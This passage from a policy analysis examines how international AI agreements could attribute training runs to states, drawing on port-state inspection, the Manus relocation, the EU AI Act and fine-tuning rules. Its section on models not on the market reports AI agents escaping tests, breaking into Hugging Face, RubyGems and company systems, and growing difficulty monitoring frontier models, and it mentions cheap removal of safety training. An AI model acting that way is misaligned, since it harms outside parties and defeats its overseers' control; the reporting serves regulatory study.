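Port states can enforce shipping standards without deciding which state a ship really belongs to. Under the Paris Memorandum of 1982, maritime authorities in Europe, later joined by Canada's, inspect foreign ships in their ports against the main international safety and pollution conventions. They hold ships to the same standards even if the flag state has not joined the convention. An inspector who finds serious defects can detain the ship until the owner repairs them.

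The authorities share their results and rank flags by their ships' detention record over three years. They generally inspect high-risk ships about every six months, while low-risk ships may go two years or more without an inspection. Roughly 3 to 4% of inspections in recent years have led to a detention, but this rate is hard to interpret because inspectors visit risky ships more often. Detention puts financial pressure on owners, since an owner who saves money by using a badly run flag may lose it while the ship is held in port.

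The largest open registers now have good records. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports ratings by the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners. The Bahamas, Liberia, Malta, the Marshall Islands and Panama each had at most one negative mark on 19 criteria, which include port inspection results, and so did no worse than China, Greece or Japan. The ratings suggest that a state can register foreign companies' ships and still oversee them adequately, but they come from the industry and partly reward signing treaties, so they don't prove that port inspections made ships safer.

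Inspection works badly on ships that avoid strict ports. Older tankers with unclear owners, known as the shadow fleet, carry oil in breach of sanctions. UNCTAD reports that the average time between a sanction and a new flag halved in 2025 for these ships and others under sanctions. Some registrations are fraudulent. UNCTAD also reports that the International Maritime Organization is preparing guidelines on registration, but these will be voluntary.

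A port state can also cause flag changes by basing its rules on the flag. The United States planned port fees that would have applied to ships registered in Hong Kong. Lloyd's List attributed much of the 24.9% growth in Singapore's register to owners moving ships there from Hong Kong's before the fees were due. Washington then suspended the plan. The ships were the same under either flag, which is a good reason to base inspections on a ship's condition.

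For AI, the state that hosts the data center is the closest equivalent of a port state. C can demand to see records of the example run while the chips are on its territory. The state where the model is deployed is the other equivalent, because F can refuse to admit an untested model. Neither C nor F has to settle the developer's nationality first.

But a ship has to return to port for as long as it trades, while C has nothing left to detain once the developer has copied the weights elsewhere. Port inspectors also have agreed standards for hulls, engines and lifeboats, but no comparable list exists yet for training runs. Host and market states would be more effective if they shared test results and treated developers from outside the agreement the same as those inside it, as port states do with ships.

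### Manus

Manus is the best-documented case of an AI company changing countries. It makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and it isn't known to have trained a frontier model. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing in 2022.

Manus moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) places the move almost immediately after the US Treasury raised questions about a $75 million investment in the company by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. Manus cut most of its staff in China and stopped offering its service there. Beijing reportedly approved the move.

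On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion. China's National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the purchase on 27 April 2026 and ordered the parties to undo it. The Straits Times' *What China’s blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups* reports that state television described the company's path as "washing-style" overseas expansion. Analysts told the newspaper that Beijing was asserting control over strategic technology developed in China, wherever the company was based.

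The order worked. In August, Tencent and other earlier shareholders bought Manus back, according to Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026), and on 1 September Manus announced that it was independent again. In October its parent raised more than $500 million from a group led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026). By then Manus was hiring a team to build products for China (Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*).

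If an agreement assigned companies to states by the headquarters of their ultimate parent, Manus would have been Chinese until mid-2025, then Singaporean, then American under Meta, then Singaporean again. None of these classifications would have reflected China's claim, which was based on where the technology came from. If a pledge used origin as the test, a company could never escape it by moving, but China would remain answerable for a developer whose staff, computers and customers had all left years before.

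China's method was also narrower than a nationality rule. China blocked a sale to a foreign buyer, which doesn't show that it could have stopped Manus from training a model in Singapore.

### Why companies move

The worry behind a genuine-link test is that developers will move to escape safety rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe this kind of choice in three steps. A government regulates an activity on its territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or move the activity abroad and keep selling to the same customers. If they move it, the government either tolerates this or extends its law to what they do abroad. A company therefore gains by moving if:

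saving from laxer rules > cost of moving + expected cost of the government's response

Moving is usually cheaper for digital services than for businesses with large physical assets, which a state can seize. Even so, Lancieri and colleagues think companies rarely move to evade rules, partly because they expect governments to respond. For example, after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which covers data that American companies hold anywhere.

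Governments may also compete to attract companies. Ireland offered technology firms low taxes and light regulation, while other EU countries bore some of the costs. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives. A state that marketed itself as a home for AI developers would be acting much like Ireland, or like Liberia, which lets foreign shipowners register their vessels there.

The table lists the documented moves closest to the case of an AI developer.

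| Who moved | What moved | Main reason reported |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, to Singapore | Headquarters and operations | Access to American capital |
| Shein, an online retailer, to Singapore | Headquarters | A neutral base between China and the United States |
| Chinese cryptocurrency founders, to Singapore | Founders and their businesses | Crackdowns in China |
| Alibaba and ByteDance, to Southeast Asia | Training runs | Access to chips |
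| Google, for its book search | Scanning, which it did in the United States | American copyright law |

Customers and access to American models probably mattered too. An investor quoted by The Straits Times said Chinese founders go to Singapore for both, as well as for Western capital. But the timing of Manus's move suggests that the Treasury's questions about Benchmark's investment prompted it. None of the reports attributes the move to chips.

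The cryptocurrency founders moved to escape financial regulation, but none of the five cases shows an AI company leaving to avoid a safety rule. This is weak evidence that developers would stay, because few safety rules so far have been burdensome enough to be worth escaping. A limit that stopped a developer from training its next model would be a much stronger reason to leave.

The Google case also suggests that companies would rather move an activity than their headquarters. Google scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law allowed it, and still offered the service in Europe. A developer facing a strict territorial rule could do the same with a training run. Moving the training run wouldn't help under a nationality rule, so the developer would have more reason to move its headquarters.

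### A link test for developers

The headquarters rule in the previous section could include a check of this kind:

> A training run counts towards the state where the developer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. If at least three of the following are in one other state, it counts towards that state instead:
>
> (a) the executives who approved the run;
> (b) most of the staff who design and direct it;
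> (c) most of the people with access to the full weights;
> (d) most of the people who can stop the run themselves.

Only one state can have three of the four, so the test can't count a run twice. If no state has three, the run counts for the headquarters state, so no run is left out. Unlike Article 91, the text specifies what happens when the link is missing.

Part (d) refers to people with the technical means to stop the run. A chief executive can usually order a stop from anywhere, so including people who can give that order would in effect count the executives twice.

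The subsidiary in B clearly fails this test because, although it signs the contracts, the staff who designed the run and can stop it are in A. The table is based on two further assumptions, that A's executives approved the run and that access to the weights is also in A. The last column covers the case where the group tries to become a company from B by making the subsidiary its ultimate parent and moving the group's senior executives to B.

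| Fact | Example run | After the group moves its headquarters to B |
|---|---|---|
| Executives who approved the run | A | B |
| Staff who design and direct it | A | A |
| People with access to the weights | A | A |
| People who can stop it | A | A |
| **State that counts the run** | **A** | **A** |

The group could still easily get around the test by giving a dozen engineers in B the only credentials for accessing the weights and stopping the run. The run would then be attributed to B, even though hundreds of researchers stayed in A. This may be acceptable if the arrangement is real, since B could order those engineers to lock the weights or halt the run. It is a sham if people in A keep a second set of credentials or tell the engineers what to do.

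Payroll records, access logs and a drill would help inspectors tell the difference. In the drill, B would order its local staff to pause the run for ten minutes without contacting anyone in A. Developers save their work regularly during training, so a short pause would cause little disruption.

A corporate group could also scatter its staff so that no state had three of the four, and the location of its headquarters would then determine attribution. To discourage last-minute moves, the agreement could base attribution on where each group of people mainly worked during the year before the run, although the executives could still move a year ahead.

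The test should treat a company that really moves its leaders, researchers and controls to B as B's company. But B may still not regulate it carefully. Liberia can have every legal power over a ship and still depend on foreign ports to find the ship's defects, and B might similarly need C and F to check its oversight of the company.

### When a developer leaves during a run

The Law of the Sea Convention bars a ship from changing its flag during a voyage, except after a real transfer of ownership or change of registry. The exceptions are broad, but the principle is useful for training runs, which also have a beginning and an end.

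Suppose the developer of the example run completes 1.2×10^26 of the 2×10^26 FLOP, then moves everything in the link test from A to G, a state that has made no pledge.

| Exit rule | A counts | Left uncounted |
|---|---|---|
| Home state at the end of the run | 0 | 2×10^26 |
| Each home state counts the part done while the developer was there | 1.2×10^26 | 0.8×10^26 |
| Home state at the start of the run | 2×10^26 | 0 |

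The last option is best for a limit on computation, because leaving would not free any of A's allowance. It is somewhat unfair to A, which would answer for 0.8×10^26 FLOP even though it could no longer order the developer to stop. A could protect itself by requiring notice before a developer leaves and by charging the departing company for the allowance it used.

A duty to test the model has to pass to someone who can perform it. Here the agreement could borrow the handover rule for nuclear material and keep A responsible until another party takes over:

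> A training run counts towards whichever state is the developer's home state on the day the run starts. If the developer moves or changes owners before the model has passed its required tests, that state keeps its duties until another party accepts them in writing. If the new home state is not a party, host states must suspend the run until a party accepts the duties.

The threat of suspension gives the developer a reason to arrange the handover before leaving, even if A will have little power over the developer afterwards.

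Changes of ownership need the same treatment, because they can take longer than a training run. On 27 April, China ordered Meta and Manus to separate. *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems from the start of June. Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September, 127 days after the order, whereas the example run takes only 77 days. A developer in a similar dispute could start and finish the run before anyone knew which company would own the model.

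After a separation, both companies might also keep a copy of the weights. The exit rule should require them to list every copy, and any further training on a copy should count for the home state of the company that does it. If one of those companies were based in G and also rented its machines outside the agreement, no party would count that training, and F might be able to put pressure on the company only through control over its own market.

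## Counting models by deployment market

Under the market rule, a state is responsible for the models that people there can use, regardless of the developer's nationality or where it trained them. The European Union has the most developed law of this kind. In 2026 its regulators had to decide how far that law covers harm from models that developers were still testing.

### What the EU AI Act covers

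Article 2 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*) applies to companies that place general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. It also applies to AI systems, meaning products built on a model, that companies run from abroad if somebody uses the output in the EU.

According to the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The law firm Freshfields lists the Commission's examples, which include a cloud service, a public repository, a mobile app, a chatbot on a website and an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. If F had the same law, the model from the example run would count there from the first day someone in F could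 open the chatbot.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can place a model on the market even by using it internally, if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so needs stricter safeguards, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The example run uses 20 times that much compute. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. At a steady pace over 77 days, the run would pass 10^25 FLOP on the fourth day, so the notice would be due by day 18 at the latest. A market rule can therefore give a state some warning during training if the developer already intends to sell there.

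### A representative and a regulator

Because a foreign developer may have no office in the EU, Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires it to appoint a representative established there before it places a general-purpose model on the EU market (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The representative must check that the developer has prepared its technical documentation, keep a copy for ten years and answer the regulator's questions. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the regulator why. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

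This gives the regulator someone within reach of its courts, which F would otherwise lack. But the representative knows only what the developer passes on and can't stop a training run.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, regulates general-purpose models, and its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act a few days earlier postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, but did not change that date, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The AI Office can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and restrict or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million.

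So far the Office has mostly requested information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests in August, one on safety and security and one to more than 30 companies about their training data. It dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The Office has about 125 staff. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers that far too few.

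The arrangement also complicates pledges by individual EU countries. Finland, France and the Netherlands backed the Paris declaration, but the Commission supervises general-purpose models on their behalf. If a market-based agreement made France responsible for every model on sale there, French regulators would mostly lack the power to carry out that duty. The EU could instead join as a single market, as it does in many trade agreements.

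### Other laws that look at the market

South Korea's AI Basic Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in Korea. One of the criteria is an average of a million Korean users a day, so a developer with few users there may not need a representative.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies that develop the technology without offering it to that public. The measures would therefore not cover a Chinese developer that trained a model only for foreign customers, although other Chinese laws would still apply. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the authorities can have it blocked.

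The two best-known American state laws are less closely tied to the deployment market. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that California's S.B. 53 and the final version of New York's RAISE Act both focus on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. California defines a frontier developer by what it has trained or started to train, with no minimum number of Californian users. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed covered models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

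| Law | What brings a model under it | Can it cover a model nobody outside the company uses? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Supply on the EU market, or certain internal uses | Disputed |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | An effect on the Korean market or users | Possibly, if it affects people in Korea |
| China's generative AI measures | A service offered to the public in mainland China | No |
| California's S.B. 53 | Training above 10^26 FLOP | Yes, and large developers must report on risks from internal use |
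| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | Development, deployment or operation in New York | Yes, if the developer builds or runs it there |

The number of models a market state would have to examine depends heavily on the compute threshold. In a May 2026 count cited by CSIS, Epoch AI found three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen more above 10^25. Both figures are probably too low, because developers seldom disclose how much compute they use for training.

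### Counting a model in full or dividing it

A market rule can either count the whole training run in every market or divide it among the markets. The table applies both methods to the example run, whose model gets 50% of its use in F, 20% in A, 10% in C and 20% in other countries.

| Market | Full counting | Division by use |
|---|---|---|
| F | 2×10^26 | 10^26 |
| A | 2×10^26 | 0.4×10^26 |
| C | 2×10^26 | 0.2×10^26 |
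| Elsewhere | 2×10^26 for each state | 0.4×10^26 in all |

With full counting, a state with 1% of users has the same count as F. If the developer offered the model in 150 countries, those countries' pledges would add up to 3×10^28 FLOP, 150 times the computing that took place. That total is useless as a measure of world training, but full counting is reasonable for a testing duty, since a government has much the same reason to want a dangerous model tested whether the model has a thousand users there or a million. The EU would count the run once if it joined as a bloc and 27 times if its members joined separately.

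Dividing the run's computation among states keeps the total at 2×10^26 FLOP, which suits a limit on computation. But F's share is exactly 10^26 FLOP, so F would have to report if the threshold is "at least" that amount but not if it is "more than" that amount. Every other state's share is well below the threshold. As with runs split among data centers, the threshold has to apply to the whole run before its computation is divided.

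The parties would also have to agree on what to divide by. Suppose the shares above are shares of users, but A's customers are mostly companies that pay more and set the model longer tasks. With invented figures for revenue and computing, the shares might look like this:

| Basis for division | A's share | A's count | F's share | F's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 20% | 0.4×10^26 | 50% | 10^26 |
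| Revenue | 45% | 0.9×10^26 | 25% | 0.5×10^26 |
| Computing used to serve customers | 40% | 0.8×10^26 | 30% | 0.6×10^26 |

The number of users is the easiest measure to explain to the public, but it counts someone who asks one question a month the same as someone who runs the model all day. Revenue is easier to audit because companies already keep accounts, but it leaves out free use and depends on prices. The amount of computing used is probably the best measure of how much a country uses a model, but only the developer or its cloud company can measure it, and they would have to record where the customer was as well as where the machines were.

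Published figures are a poor substitute for any of these. Anthropic's Economic Index attributed 21.6% of Claude conversations in August 2025 to the United States and 7.2% to India, the second-highest share. If the example run's model had the same pattern of use, the United States would count 0.43×10^26 FLOP and India 0.14×10^26, and no state would reach the threshold on its own. The usage figures are more than a year old. They cover free and individual paid accounts but leave out use through the API, which includes much of the business use. They also cover only Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China.

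Each country's share of a model's use can't be measured until the developer releases the model, so a state that had promised to limit its total would learn only then how much of its allowance the training run had used. The parties could start with the shares for the developer's previous model and correct them after a year. A new developer has no previous model, so its run might have to count provisionally towards its home state's total.

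### Influence through market access

Like most countries, F has neither the data centers nor the company. The market rule gives such countries a say in how developers test their models. The EU requires American developers to evaluate their models, report incidents and protect against theft on the same terms as French developers. These duties stay the same if a developer moves its headquarters or training run to another country.

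A state's influence over a developer depends on the size of its market, though. A developer would lose half its users by leaving F. If a country with 1% of users asked for an expensive test, the developer might well decide that the country wasn't worth the cost. Small states can partly overcome this by acting together, as the EU's members do, but they then need to share a regulator or accept one another's tests.

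Timing is a more serious weakness for a pledge to prevent dangerous training, because F can usually act only once the weights exist. By then the developer may be using the model internally, or someone may have stolen it. Notice during training would help F prepare but wouldn't let it stop the run.

For the same reason, it seems unfair to count half of the computation against F under a limit. Critics of consumption-based carbon accounting similarly object to holding importers responsible for emissions they don't control.

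### Downloads, resellers and hidden locations

If the developer publishes the weights, people in every country can download them. The EU treats publication in a repository as one way of placing a model on the market, so full counting still works in principle. Dividing the model among countries by use doesn't work, because nobody knows how often people run their copies or where. Download counts are a bad proxy for use, since one company may download the model once and serve millions of customers with it.

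Resellers cause a different problem. A company in C may build the model into a customer service product and sell it in F, but the developer's records show a single customer in C. An agreement should count the use in F, where the final customers are, and require resellers to report totals by country, though they need not identify anyone.

The developer may also have refused to sell in F. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that puts the model into its own product and sells it there is treated as the model's provider. This keeps someone responsible, but the reseller may know very little about how the developer trained the model. (A company that modifies a model raises a separate question about who the provider is.)

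Some users connect through a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country. If a fifth of F's users did this, F's recorded share would drop from 50% to 40% and its count from 10^26 to 0.8×10^26 FLOP. Billing addresses would correct some of the error for paying customers.

A state can also put pressure on distributors within its reach. When an EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026, the Commission sent questions about such apps to Apple's App Store, Google Play, Google Search and Meta, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). This works for apps that most people find through a few large companies, but it would work less well for model weights that users can copy directly from one another.

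### Harm from models that are not on the market

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), more than 700 agents took part. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. OpenAI was not offering that model to customers in any country.

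| Rule | State answerable for the internal-only model |
|---|---|
| Territorial | Wherever OpenAI trained it, probably the United States |
| Nationality | United States |
| Market | None |

There have been other such cases. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it took to be part of the exercise. Anthropic has reported similar incidents. If a model involved in one of these tests was also on sale, a market rule would make the states where it was sold answerable for the model, even though they would have had no particular knowledge of the test.

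The Commission says that the AI Act covers such incidents. It told Soares that developers' duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the developer retires the model. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act applies "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, The New Indian Express reports. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, say that the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development.

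The Act's text gives the lawmakers considerable support. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the exclusion the same way in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market.

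The Act might still apply despite the exclusion in Article 2(8), which doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an agent escaping from a closed test doesn't fit that definition well. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, models with systemic risk should also "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. But the same recital leaves out models that developers use only for research before release, so "always" may do little to extend the obligations to them.

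Internal use is the most promising of the three. If OpenAI had used the research model in a process essential to its commercial service, the Commission could argue that the model was already on the market. Andrš warns companies against assuming that models kept in-house fall outside the Act, and points to the growing use of AI in developing new models. It is unclear whether that work is "essential" to a service that customers already have. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle this, since the Commission's guidelines aren't binding.

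Regnier's version also depends on a different ground of jurisdiction. A rule that applies because an escaped agent damages European systems is based on effects, as in the *Lotus* case, rather than on the sale of a product. The EU may well have a good claim on that ground, but an agreement that attributed models by market would not record it unless the text also mentioned effects.

The Commission has struggled to find out what happened in these incidents. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report that the Act required on the RubyGems incident. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that the companies did submit reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies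 sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

A market rule could cover more of these cases by treating a developer's own staff and outside testers as users:

> A model is in use in a state from the day anyone there runs it for research, testing, internal work or a customer.

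The research model would then have fallen under the American pledge before the break-in, because OpenAI's staff in California had access to it. If the developer had also sent it to testers in London, the United Kingdom would have counted it too. Before release, this version gives nearly the same result as a nationality rule, because most of the people with access usually work for the developer. It would not make the victim's state answerable, which is probably right, since that state could not have prevented the test.

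### Models withheld from a market

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find software vulnerabilities on a large scale. CSIS reports that on 12 June the US government issued an export control directive that blocked access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, for anyone who wasn't a US citizen. The EU then waited months for access to Mythos for testing. An EU official told AFP that this could happen again, according to a report carried by The New Indian Express.

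Suppose the developer of the example run withheld its model from F. Under full counting, F's count would fall from 2×10^26 FLOP to zero. Under division, the remaining markets would have to absorb F's half:

| Market | Count if sold in F | Count if withheld from F |
|---|---|---|
| F | 10^26 | 0 |
| A | 0.4×10^26 | 0.8×10^26 |
| C | 0.2×10^26 | 0.4×10^26 |
| Elsewhere | 0.4×10^26 | 0.8×10^26 |

A's count would double even though nobody in A had trained or used anything more. If A's allowance were tight, A would have a reason to press the developer to sell in F. Under a limit, F would have a reason to keep models out of its market, because doing so would reduce F's count without reducing training anywhere.

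F would also lose its formal claim to test the model, although the model might still be able to attack computers in F. An agreement could avoid this by letting any party ask for the test results of a model that people in another party's territory are using, whether or not the developer sells it to the party asking. If export controls prevented F from running the model, A could do the tests and share the results.

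The June directive restricted access by citizenship, while most market rules apply according to where a person is. A French researcher working in California would be in the American market under the EU's approach, but the directive would bar them from the model. Counting users by location is simpler because developers can usually estimate where users are and have little reason to collect their citizenship.

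## Fine-tuned versions of open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people elsewhere can use the model and change it. The most common way to change it is fine-tuning, or training the model further on new data. Merging combines the weights of several models into one, for example by averaging them. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers, which doesn't require the other model's weights.

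Suppose a developer in state L uses 3×10^24 FLOP to train a model and publishes the weights. A company in state M fine-tunes the model, and a company in state N runs the fine-tuned version for its customers. L's developer may never hear of either company, and L can't give orders to them. M can give orders to the company that fine-tuned the model, but that company did only part of the training. N can regulate the service but may know little about how the model was trained.

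### Where derivatives come from

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked derivatives of about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, identifying them by a tag in which uploaders name the base model. It excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged for home computers. The share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, while the share based on European models fell from a peak of 58% to 4%. The US share should be about 26%, since the United States is the only other region in the data.

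In South Korea the split is more even. *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee, 2026) reports a study of 1,845 models that Korean developers published on Hugging Face between January and August. Of these, 49.3% had a Chinese base model, 35.9% an American one and 14.9% a Korean one.

Some researchers assign a derived model the nationality of its base model. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) does this for 1,792 derived models. An agreement that used the same convention would make China responsible for about half of the 1,845 Korean models. If it instead used the nationality of whoever modified the model, South Korea would be responsible for all of them.

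These counts give a student's experiment the same weight as a commercial product. They also miss models that companies modify but do not release. A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track.

### The European one-third test

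Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the EU AI Act doesn't specify when a company that changes a model becomes responsible for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, address this question. Under Section 3.2, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is whether the change took more than a third of the computation that trained the original.

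A third of the computation used to train L's model is 10^24 FLOP. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original computation, the guidelines set a fallback threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3×10^24) for original models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3×10^22) for others. L's model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, so the lower fallback would normally apply.

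| Change to L's model | Share of the original | New provider if the original figure is known? | New provider under the fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 0.003% | No | No |
| 10^23 FLOP | 3% | No | Yes |
| 1.2×10^24 FLOP | 40% | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, oddly, the company in M could become a provider only because L's developer kept the original model's training computation secret. The last row is less certain, because the guidelines accept estimates of training computation with an error of up to 30%. If M's company estimated the original at 3.9×10^24 FLOP, a third would be 1.3×10^24 and its change would fall below the threshold.

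The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. A fixed number would therefore treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. But a one-third threshold is high for the largest models. If the developer of the example run published its weights, a modifier would need almost 6.7×10^25 FLOP to become the provider, or about 86 days on 10,000 B200 chips at 40% utilization. Three companies could also modify L's model one after another, each adding 0.9×10^24 FLOP. Together they would add 90% of the model's original training compute, but none of them would exceed the threshold.

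A modifier who does pass it has lighter duties than the original developer and must document only the change and the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

If a developer excludes the EU market and another company sells a product there built on the developer's model, that company becomes the model's provider even if it has done no training. The test doesn't change this rule. When customers fine-tune a model through the developer's service, the guidelines suggest looking at who controls the weights, which would usually be the developer.

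### Adding up the computing

Under the same guidelines, the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to a cumulative total, so a company that starts from existing weights includes the computing that produced them. Merging two models that took 4×10^24 and 7×10^24 FLOP therefore gives a total of 1.1×10^25 FLOP. The merging itself needs almost no computing, too little to make the company a provider under the one-third test, so it is unclear who would have to notify the Commission.

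Distillation has the opposite effect, because the guidelines leave out the computing used to train the model whose answers the developer copied. The developer must count the computing used to generate those answers, unless they are publicly accessible. A capable model could therefore have a small official total even though much of its ability comes from a much larger model.

California's S.B. 53 also counts initial training plus subsequent fine-tuning or modifications toward its 10^26 FLOP threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Before the law passed, a reader commenting on the essay *More on SB 53* quoted the bill's compute clause, which includes material modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company that trained a model with 9×10^25 FLOP and fine-tuned it with another 2×10^25 would therefore exceed the threshold.

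The wording is harder to apply when a second company does the fine-tuning. The essay argued that the second company would have no obligations, because the bill defined a developer by the computing that developer had used. The reader asked why the original training run wouldn't count as well. If it doesn't count, neither company in the example reaches 10^26 operations, so the law doesn't cover a model that took 1.1×10^26. If it does, somebody who fine-tuned a 1.5×10^26 model for an afternoon would become a frontier developer, although the law's revenue test would exempt smaller companies from its heaviest duties.

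Under a limit on computation, using cumulative totals would also mean counting the base model's training repeatedly. If 1,000 companies fine-tuned L's model and each company's home state counted the original run, the total would exceed 3×10^27 FLOP. As with computing used to generate training data, the cumulative figure should be used only to determine whether a model meets the threshold, and the modifier's state should subtract only the new computing from its allowance.

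### Small changes that remove safeguards

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported undoing the safety training of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. If that money had paid for 100 hours on an H100 at full speed, the change would have taken about 3.6×10^20 FLOP, or 0.04% of the computing used to train Llama 2. The experiment is old and concerns one family of models, and some developers have since tried to make safeguards harder to remove. Still, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) catalogues 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face. That is too many for such changes to require a frontier developer's budget.

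A compute test will miss nearly all of these. Lowering the threshold from a third of the original computing to 1% wouldn't help much, and would cover many harmless modifications, such as teaching a model legal vocabulary in Finnish. The European Commission's underlying standard, a significant change in systemic risk, seems broad enough to cover the removal of safeguards. But the Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computing. A company that removed the safeguards from L's model could reasonably conclude that it had no provider's duties.

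The Commission's reason for the one-third threshold suggests that smaller changes should be attributed to the original developer. The Commission considers that the developer can't reasonably foresee how a change above that size would alter the systemic risk. This implies that the developer can be expected to foresee at least some smaller changes, and the removal of safeguards is among the easiest to predict.

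### Cursor and Kimi

In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of programming software, released a coding model called Composer 2 without disclosing that it was built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reports that a programmer noticed the name "kimi-k2p5" in the identifier Cursor's service returned. Moonshot then confirmed that Cursor was using the model under an authorized commercial arrangement, through the hosting company Fireworks AI. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

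Lee Robinson, Cursor's head of developer education, said only about a quarter of the computing spent on the final model came from the base (The Indian Express, *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*, 2026). If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as the base, or nine times what the European test requires. Cursor put its share for the next version, Composer 2.5, at 85% (The Decoder, *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*), which is 5.7 times the base. Both figures come from Cursor, which had an interest in stressing its contribution.

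Composer 2 is mostly American if judged by computing, but Chinese under the convention that a derivative takes its base model's nationality. The choice matters in practice. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the congressional investigation recommended prohibiting "PRC-developed AI models" in federal systems and contracts. Anyone drafting that ban has to decide whether it covers a product like Composer. Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, told the investigators it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

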